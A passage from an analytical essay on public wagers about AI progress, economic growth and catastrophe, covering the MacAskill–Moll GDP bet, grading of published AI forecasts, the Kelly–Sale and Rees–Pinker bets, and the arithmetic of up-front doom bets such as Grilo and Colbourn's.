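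MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level reached in any quarter at least a year earlier. Using the previous peak excludes growth that only makes up for an earlier fall. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 within a year, it would have grown by almost 18% but would be no higher than the old peak. The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

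MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho, bringing the totals to $60,000 and $240,000. The bet had apparently grown by November. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives Moll's side as $80,000 against $20,000 and names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson as supporters of opposite sides.

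At four to one, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of explosive growth is 60/300, or 20%. He can therefore think it unlikely and still accept. The bets in this section differ widely in how much confidence they require:

| Bet | Stake on fast progress | Stake against | Break-even probability of fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and Marcus, ten tasks | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| Helm-Burger and Barnett/Besiroglu, milestones by 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% |
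| Tomás B. and Barnett/Besiroglu, milestones by 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| Besiroglu and Litt, mathematics papers | $250 | $750 | 25% |
| MacAskill's side and Moll's side, growth | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |

The break-even probability of 20% is correct only if a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. The bettors have adjusted the payments for inflation, but people in a much richer country would still value an extra dollar less. If winning dollars are worth only 1/*k* as much as losing ones, MacAskill's side breaks even at *k*/(*k* + 4). A single year of 15% growth (*k* = 1.15) raises the figure only to 22%. If the boom is expected to last and halves the value of a dollar, the figure rises to 33%. Moll's side could then expect to gain even if it put the chance of explosive growth at 30%. Someone who loses their job to AI could instead value an extra dollar more, and a payout would work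 like insurance.

MacAskill's winnings would go to charities working on AI safety and other existential risks, but the money may come too late to help. A commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer had raised this problem, pointing out that extra money is better in a world "where it's still useful." The problem is most severe for bets on human extinction, because if extinction happened, no one would be left to use the winnings.

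The bet has no escrow, so each loser will pay the winner directly. The parties call it "an honor commitment backed by reputation", and Ho could owe $200,000 with only his reputation to make him pay. But everyone can keep their money invested until the bet is settled, which avoids the lost returns that make long-running wagers on Long Bets so expensive.

An official statistic is much harder to dispute than a panel's judgment of screenplays, but the 15% threshold misses much of the disagreement. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they are extremely optimistic about what AI will be able to do. They doubt that this will quickly raise output, because explosive growth also requires, among other things, that firms automate the whole economy quickly and that consumers keep spending on the things AI makes. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the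 next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. If growth reached 12%, Moll would win the bet even though his argument had failed.

Barnett has taken the optimists' side of a similar bet with Ted Sanders. Barnett can win if world output rises 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043. Caplan, who won his first 21 bets, says in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* that he is ready to bet against Barnett on growth too, though he expects to lose their earlier bet about AI.

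### Grading people who do not bet

A bet can hold forecasters to account only if they agree to it. All these bettors volunteered, but Musk, whose forecasts reach far more people than Barnett's or Litt's, did not. Forecasts that people have already published can be graded without their consent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as missed. *2025 in AI predictions* calls it "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. Musk never agreed to a definition of "smarter", so he could dispute either verdict.

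In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared several groups' forecasts, and his own, with the previous 18 months of progress.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
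| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that the general public underestimated AI progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who expected their six-month predictions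 to take six to 18 months would have done well. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment so far.

In a large tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on short-run questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The results above don't show that superforecasters are generally worse than experts.

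The Ledger seems to contradict Todd about company leaders. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, including one each from Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The two disagree mostly because they score forecasts differently. The Ledger marks a forecast as missed if it hasn't come true by its deadline, even if it comes true three months later, while Todd considers how late it was. The Ledger also selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

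How late a forecast appears also depends on how its predictions are averaged. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid AI progress. They found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories, and 75% when they averaged over individual predictions. They preferred the less flattering figure, though by July new data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%.

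Two people making a bet can settle such questions beforehand. The Ledger's only correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It came from a bet that Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for predicting that AI will destroy humanity, had made with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

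## Bets with people who predict catastrophe

Yudkowsky could be right about the Olympiad and get credit for it, but if he is right that AI will destroy humanity, nobody will be left to pay him or admit that he won. Bets on lesser disasters avoid this problem, but two well-known ones were still hard to settle.

### Kelly against Sale

Kelly's 1995 bet with Kirkpatrick Sale came out of an interview for Wired. Sale was notorious for smashing computers with a sledgehammer, in the tradition of the Luddites, and he expected civilisation to collapse within 25 years. In *2020* (CounterPunch, 2019), he remembered Kelly's questions as hostile from the start. When Kelly pressed him for details, Sale gave three measures of collapse. The dollar, the yen and the mark would become worthless. The poor would rise up against the rich, both within countries and between them. Environmental damage would make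 places such as Australia and most of Africa unlivable.

According to an account reproduced in an Elon University archive, Kelly then pulled out a $1,000 cheque made out to Bill Patrick, who edited both men's books, and bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of the three disasters. Sale wrote a cheque too.

Patrick gave his decision on 31 December 2020, and *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) prints it in full. He judged the three predictions separately. He gave Sale the environment, because after that year's fires, floods and hurricanes it was hard to deny that the world was at least close to disaster. He gave Kelly an easy win on the economy, since the Dow Jones index had recently reached 30,000 and the main currencies were sound despite the pandemic. He called war between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale. He ruled that Kelly had won the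 bet, though he called it "a squeaker", because he read the terms as requiring Sale to be right on all three.

Sale rejected the ruling. *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (Rad Geek People's Daily, 2021) quotes his protest to Wired that the world was "much closer to my prediction" and Kelly's reply, from which it takes its title.

Sale had a point about the wording. "Not even close" is a stronger claim than "not all three", and Patrick himself scored the world as close on two of them. But a world with sound currencies is far from a global currency collapse, so Patrick probably reached the right result. Kelly conceded that "close" was a poor word for a bet and said he would not have allowed it if they had written out the terms. He offered Sale double or nothing on 2045, but Sale did not accept.

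### Rees against Pinker

The astronomer Martin Rees made his prediction on Long Bets itself, with much tighter terms. He predicted that a single instance of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, for stakes of $400 (Long Now Foundation, 2020). The rule for counting casualties, quoted in Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, uses the highest figure from three health bodies and excludes deaths that the pathogen caused only indirectly.

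Rees argued that most of the risk from biotechnology comes from rare, extreme events, and that years without one can make people falsely confident. Pinker answered that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still could engineer a superbug. He also thought that pessimists have an unfair advantage in public argument because they seem responsible while optimists seem complacent.

COVID-19 then caused well over a million casualties. The terms excluded natural pandemics but gave no way to decide whether a pandemic was natural, and the outcome of the bet now depended entirely on the virus's origin. If it had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, Rees had won.

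The bet came due in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed immediately to wait for better evidence (Rees 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*). According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker explained in *Betting men* (2024) that they had adopted a Metaculus question because their own terms were too vague to settle the bet. The question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (Metaculus 2020), resolved to no, so Pinker won.

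Ridley had foreseen this result and thought it would be the wrong one. Most of the agencies had taken no position, and he saw no chance that the Chinese agency would blame a Chinese laboratory. In December 2024 he asked Rees and Pinker what they believed. Rees thought the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put its probability at 60%. Pinker was therefore about to win, although both men thought Rees probably deserved to.

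The evidence on COVID-19's origin has not become clearer since. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. That June, a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that most peer-reviewed evidence pointed to an animal source, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*. Other suspected man-made disasters may be just as hard to judge, because anyone who caused one has a reason to hide the evidence.

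### Why an ordinary bet on extinction fails

Caplan and his fellow economist Tyler Cowen have both challenged people who predict human extinction from AI to bet on it, in keeping with Caplan's Bettors' Oath.

Long Bets can't usefully host a bet on human extinction. Both sides pay in at the start, and the foundation pays the winner's charity only after the end date. Suppose Yudkowsky staked $1,000 on extinction by 2030 against a sceptic's $1,000. If humanity survived, his money would go to the sceptic's charity. If it didn't, nobody would be left to judge the bet or receive the money. Yudkowsky therefore couldn't gain from the bet even if he were 99% sure of extinction, and the sceptic would win in any outcome he survived. Anyone would be right to refuse Yudkowsky's side, so refusing it isn't evidence of what a person believes.

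### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect if they are right. Caplan and Yudkowsky got round this in January 2017 with an up-front bet, in which the person predicting catastrophe is paid at once and repays more later if it has not happened. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

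To find the break-even probability, let *S* be the sum the pessimist receives now, *R* the sum he repays after *T* years, and *r* the yearly return on money. If *p* is the probability of doom, he repays only with probability 1 − *p*, so his expected repayment is (1 − *p*)*R*. By then the money he received would have grown to *S*(1 + *r*)^*T*. The two are equal when

*p* = 1 − (*S*/*R*)(1 + *r*)^*T*.

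A pessimist who puts the probability of doom above this figure and a sceptic who puts it below both expect to gain. Because the repayment rises with inflation, *r* has to be the return after inflation.

In Caplan and Yudkowsky's two-for-one bet, the break-even probability of the world ending depends on what Caplan could earn by investing his $100 for 13 years. If money earned nothing, it would be 50%. At a 5% return, $100 grows to about $189, and the break-even probability falls to 6%. With a return above 5.5%, Caplan would do better to invest the $100 even if he were certain that the world would survive.

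A larger and shorter bet followed in 2024. Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. To raise more money for animals, he wanted to bet with someone very worried about AI, and he chose Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028.

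Grilo counted the period as 3.67 years and assumed a 5% return, the long-run average for global shares after inflation. The €10,000 would have grown by a factor of 1.05^3.67, or about 1.20, so the break-even probability of doom is 1 − (10,000/20,000) × 1.20, or 40%. Colbourn put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%. His expected repayment was therefore €10,000 in 2024 money, less than the roughly €12,000 that the up-front payment would have grown to. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, so each could reasonably expect to gain from the bet.

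Grilo nevertheless counted on only 90% of the possible benefit. Since he thought extinction almost impossible, nearly all of his doubt must have been about whether he would be paid. He calculated that the bet would add about €8,000 to his donations, but he didn't subtract the roughly €2,000 of growth he gave up. The gain is therefore nearer €6,000.

These bets are easier to judge than Kelly's or Rees's, because if anyone is alive to judge them, the sceptic has probably won. But they cover only the most extreme outcome. If AI killed half of humanity, Colbourn's surviving heirs would still owe the money.

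### Terms that reveal almost nothing

Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, made a bet about the arrival of AGI in which his opponent paid him $1,000 up front. He agreed to repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there was no AGI in 2030. Without investment returns, he would break even at a 9% chance of AGI. But $1,000 invested at 5% after inflation grows past $1,100 in two years, and after that he comes out ahead even if AGI never arrives. Even someone who thought AGI impossible should therefore have been willing to take his side.

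The definition of AGI is also loose. The two agreed on a judge, Ramana Kumar, and a list of abilities that includes solving unfamiliar mathematical problems and withstanding adversarial questioning. The list is, in its own wording, a "moving goalpost" for Kumar to set. No one could work out Kokotajlo's view of AGI from this bet, though he may hold a very definite one.

| Bet | Received now | Repaid later, plus inflation | Break-even probability at 0% return | Break-even probability at 5% return | Equivalent yearly interest, after inflation |
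|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 50% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 50% | 40% | 21% |
| Kokotajlo and his opponent | $1,000 | $1,100 | 9% | Below zero | About 1% |

### A loan does the same job

The last column of the table matters because an up-front bet is very like a loan. In both, the pessimist receives money now and repays it only if the world survives. If he can borrow at a yearly interest rate *i*, he would then repay *S*(1 + *i*)^*T* on the loan or *R* on the bet. He should choose whichever repayment is smaller, regardless of how likely he thinks doom is.

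This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer beliefs from such bets. Someone who can borrow freely at 10% should accept Yudkowsky's terms even if he thinks doom is impossible, and refuse Colbourn's even if he is certain of doom.

Several people made the loan objection to Colbourn. He answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, despite his assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10%, though he feared that the rate might rise above 15%. A €10,000 loan would cost him about €14,200 by January 2028 at 10%, or about €16,700 at 15%, both well below €20,000 plus inflation. But the lender could seize his collateral if cryptocurrency prices fell, and he worried that the lending platform might fail. For people who can't borrow on reasonable terms, the probability of doom does affect the choice, and the break-even formula is useful again. So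 an outsider needs to know how easily a bettor can borrow, as well as the terms of the bet.

### Spending the money and paying it back

The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen objects that an up-front bet gives neither side a sensible incentive. If doom comes, the pessimist has had only a short time to spend the money, and mostly to little use. If he spends it, the sceptic has little reason to expect repayment, but if he keeps enough to repay double, he must lock up twice what he received until the catastrophe he expects.

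Someone with €20,000 in savings who wants to give €10,000 to a campaign could donate it and have €10,000 left to spend. If he instead accepts Grilo's terms and sets aside the full repayment, the campaign gets the same €10,000, but he can't spend any of his savings. He benefits from the bet only if he can repay with money he expects to earn later or would have kept anyway.

Colbourn said he was in the second position. He planned to keep about half of his wealth for the long term, because he put humanity's chance of survival at about 50%. He also expected his high-risk investments to more than double in value if humanity survived. He thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 could do much more good than €20,000 at the end of 2027, because it might help prevent the disaster. This addresses Lermen's point about the short spending period, at least for a pessimist who thinks campaigning works.

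The sceptic's risk is harder to remove, because someone who expects to die by 2028 has little selfish reason to worry about his reputation in 2029. Colbourn replied that only an immoral person would plan to default, and that betraying trust for short-term gain was the kind of behaviour that had created the danger from AI. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he valued more than the sums at stake.

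Others who wanted to bet against him asked for security. He had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. Escrow would tie up his money, and an automated cryptocurrency contract would tie up even more in case the price fell. Any security that would satisfy the sceptic again leaves the pessimist with money he can't spend. Commenters on Lermen's argument suggested letting the pessimist spend everything and giving him an extra year after the deadline to earn the repayment, but then the sceptic has to trust him for longer.

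### Betting to be believed

Colbourn bet mainly to show how seriously he took the danger. He thought Caplan and Yudkowsky had bet too little to have the effect he wanted, and offered to go as high as $250,000. Nathan Helm-Burger gave a similar reason for accepting Barnett and Besiroglu's bet on AI milestones. When somebody suggested he ask for his money up front, he said he wasn't worried about the details, because he wanted to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously.

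Colbourn's offer to bet had been open on X for about a year before Grilo accepted it. The announcement of their bet started a long discussion in which several people asked to bet against Colbourn, one for up to six figures. Colbourn had wanted an opponent who dismissed the whole danger and favoured speeding AI up, but many of these people already worried about AI and only doubted that it would kill everyone by the end of 2027.

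One critic thought it slightly bad to accept a financially poor bet for publicity while presenting it as a test of beliefs, because this makes all such bets less informative. Colbourn denied that his bet was a poor one, given his 50% estimate and the investment returns he expected. Even so, willingness to pay for publicity is better evidence of commitment to a cause than of belief in a particular probability.

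Cowen and Caplan's challenge is an even weaker test of people who refuse it. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 at 10% should turn down Colbourn's terms, which break even at 40%, but would still have ample reason to want AI development stopped. One rebuttal to the challenge draws a comparison with people who feared nuclear war, who clearly weren't hypocrites if they did not make extreme financial decisions because of it.

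### Betting on something earlier

The two sides can instead bet on events that would come before a catastrophe, when the winner could still collect, such as the advances in capability and growth that Marcus, Barnett and MacAskill bet on. But it is hard to find an event that the two sides expect differently. Barnett said that he and Besiroglu had mostly used test scores because people who expect a sudden leap in AI's power should expect high scores first, even if they expect almost no economic effects before the leap. The scores were therefore fair to both views but poor at distinguishing between them. Similarly, AI's Olympiad gold supported Yudkowsky's view of AI's mathematical ability but did not test his claim that AI will kill everyone.

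One of Lermen's commenters proposed betting on direct harm, for example that AI will cause more than 0.001 deaths per 100,000 people by 2050. If that is a yearly rate, it equals about 80 deaths a year worldwide at today's population. Many people who think extinction is absurd would expect to lose if they bet against that claim.

Lermen proposes that pessimists bet that protective policies will pass, such as a federal moratorium on new data centres in the United States. The pessimist loses money if the moratorium fails, in which case he expects to die sooner, and wins money if it passes, in which case he has a better chance of living to use it. His opponent can judge whether the moratorium will pass without having any view about doom.

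Suppose a pessimist thinks that a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing, and that humanity has a 90% chance of survival with it and 45% without it. If he values money only when humanity survives, he breaks even by betting $1 on the moratorium to win $4.50. Someone who gave it the same 10% chance but did not fear catastrophe would need to win $9. In a prediction market, the pessimist would pay up to 18 cents for a share that pays $1 if the moratorium passes. Other traders could not tell from his bid whether he thought the moratorium had an 18% chance or feared what would happen without it.

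Other commenters argued that money might be most useful after a partial success that left more safety work to pay for, and less useful if a policy solved the problem completely or had no chance of passing. A pessimist would therefore struggle to know which side to take. Commenters also objected that betting $100 that a moratorium will pass offers $100 to anyone who bets against it and helps block it.
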